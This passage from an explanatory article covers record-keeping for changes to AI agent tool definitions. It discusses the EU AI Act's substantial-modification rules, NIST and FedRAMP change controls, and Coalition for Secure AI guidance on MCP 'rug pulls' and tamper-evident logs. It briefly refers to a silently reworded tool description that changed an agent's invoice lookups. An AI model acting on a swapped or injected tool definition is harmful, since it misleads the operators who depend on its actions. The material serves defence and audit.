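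Suppose instead that the agent does rank job applicants. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

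Whether a tool change meets this test is unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, suggests that future guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks. Its list would include adding external tools and revising system prompts in ways that unlock new capabilities. Tool descriptions can end up in the system prompt, so rewording one could conceivably qualify, although correcting a typo surely wouldn't. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

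In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer has a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate it. Cases with only one change, such as a supplier replacing the underlying model with a newer version, are harder to judge.

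Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into a second system that warns when patients are getting worse. An update to the first may follow its approved plan and still make the second less accurate, even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen with two tools from different suppliers. If the provider records only changes to its own software, it may have no evidence of what went wrong.

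Providers can reduce the uncertainty by planning for tool updates in the first assessment, because changes anticipated there don't count as substantial. The plan might allow new wording that passes a fixed set of tests, and require a fresh assessment for any tool with a new purpose. Change records would then show whether each update had stayed within the plan. A provider without these records would find it hard to identify a substantial modification, although Article 12 doesn't explicitly require definition digests or tamper-evident logs.

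The July amendment gives companies a further reason to keep dated records. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities don't get this exemption. The provision doesn't specify whether a new tool counts as a significant design change. A company that relies on the exemption will therefore want records showing which tools its agent had on that date and what changed after it.

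### NIST's controls and CoSAI's advice

The US standards agency NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems. The controls are mandatory only where a law, contract or programme requires them. FedRAMP assesses cloud services for US federal agencies, and its *Configuration Management (CM)* shows which of these controls apply to those services. The last control in the table comes from Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components*.

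| Control | What it requires | A new description of `lookup_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which kinds of change to control, review each one, and keep records | Covered if the organisation lists tool definitions as a controlled kind |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse security and privacy effects before making a change | Test how the agent behaves with the new wording |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Define and enforce who may make changes | Name the people who can accept a definition |
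| CM-14, signed components | Block the installation of chosen components without an approved signature | Unclear |

CM-14's guidance concerns software and firmware, such as patches and device drivers. A server package that the operator installs fits that description, but it is unclear whether the control covers a tool definition that arrives from a remote server, which is text that nobody installs in the usual sense. An organisation could still treat the definition as a component, and would have good reason to.

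The obligations also vary by class of service. FedRAMP's baselines for Classes B, C and D all include CM-4 and CM-5, but only those for C and D include CM-3. Only Class D requires a change to be blocked automatically until somebody approves it. None of the three baselines includes the catalogue's optional control requiring two people to authorise a change.

NIST has been planning versions of these controls for AI systems, including separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposed. (The project's new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) Until NIST publishes the agent versions, organisations must decide for themselves how the general controls apply to tool definitions.

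The most specific advice comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with no power to enforce it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity checks as one of twelve categories of threat to MCP and warns that without such checks, rug pulls can go undetected. The same category covers the lack of tamper-evident logs, and another covers logs that record too little for an investigation.

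The paper says organisations "must" verify signatures and package digests, but it states that legal compliance is outside its scope. It recommends logging, at the host, client and server, which tools the agent chose, with which parameters, and in response to which prompt. How useful these logs are depends on what "prompt" means. A log of the model's full input, which includes the tool definitions, would show what the agent had read, whereas a log of only the employee's message would have omitted the sentence about euros.

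### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Saving every prompt, argument and result is the easiest way to make sure an investigator has enough evidence, but for an accounts agent it would create a second copy of the company's invoices, along with whatever employees typed into their requests. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging all interactions with agents and tools but also lists personal data in logs as a vulnerability. Both points are right, so a company has to settle the conflict by deciding how long to keep each kind of data.

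Change records and old tool definitions take up little space and contain almost no personal data beyond the names of authors and approvers, so the operator can reasonably keep them for as long as anybody might dispute a payment the agent made. Call records without arguments or results are more sensitive, because they show which employee asked for what and when. But a supplier may not discover a wrong payment until it prepares its annual accounts, so deleting these records after a month would defeat their purpose.

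The prompts, arguments and results need the most protection and can usually be deleted soonest. The operator could encrypt them and keep them for perhaps three months, extending this only for calls under investigation. Once these records are deleted, an investigator could still find the 22 lookups that used the new sentence, but would have to check the invoices to see which were in kroner. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data in an identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, regardless of the AI Act's rules on logging.

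Removing an old entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so operators usually store sensitive contents elsewhere and put only their digest in the log. They can then delete the contents without breaking the chain.

A digest in the log conceals deleted contents only if nobody can guess what they were. An invoice number in the form INV-20417 has just 100,000 possible values, so anyone with the log could compute the digest of each one and find the match. To prevent this, the host should add a long random value to the contents before computing the digest, and store that value with the contents. Once the operator deletes both, the digest no longer reveals anything useful.
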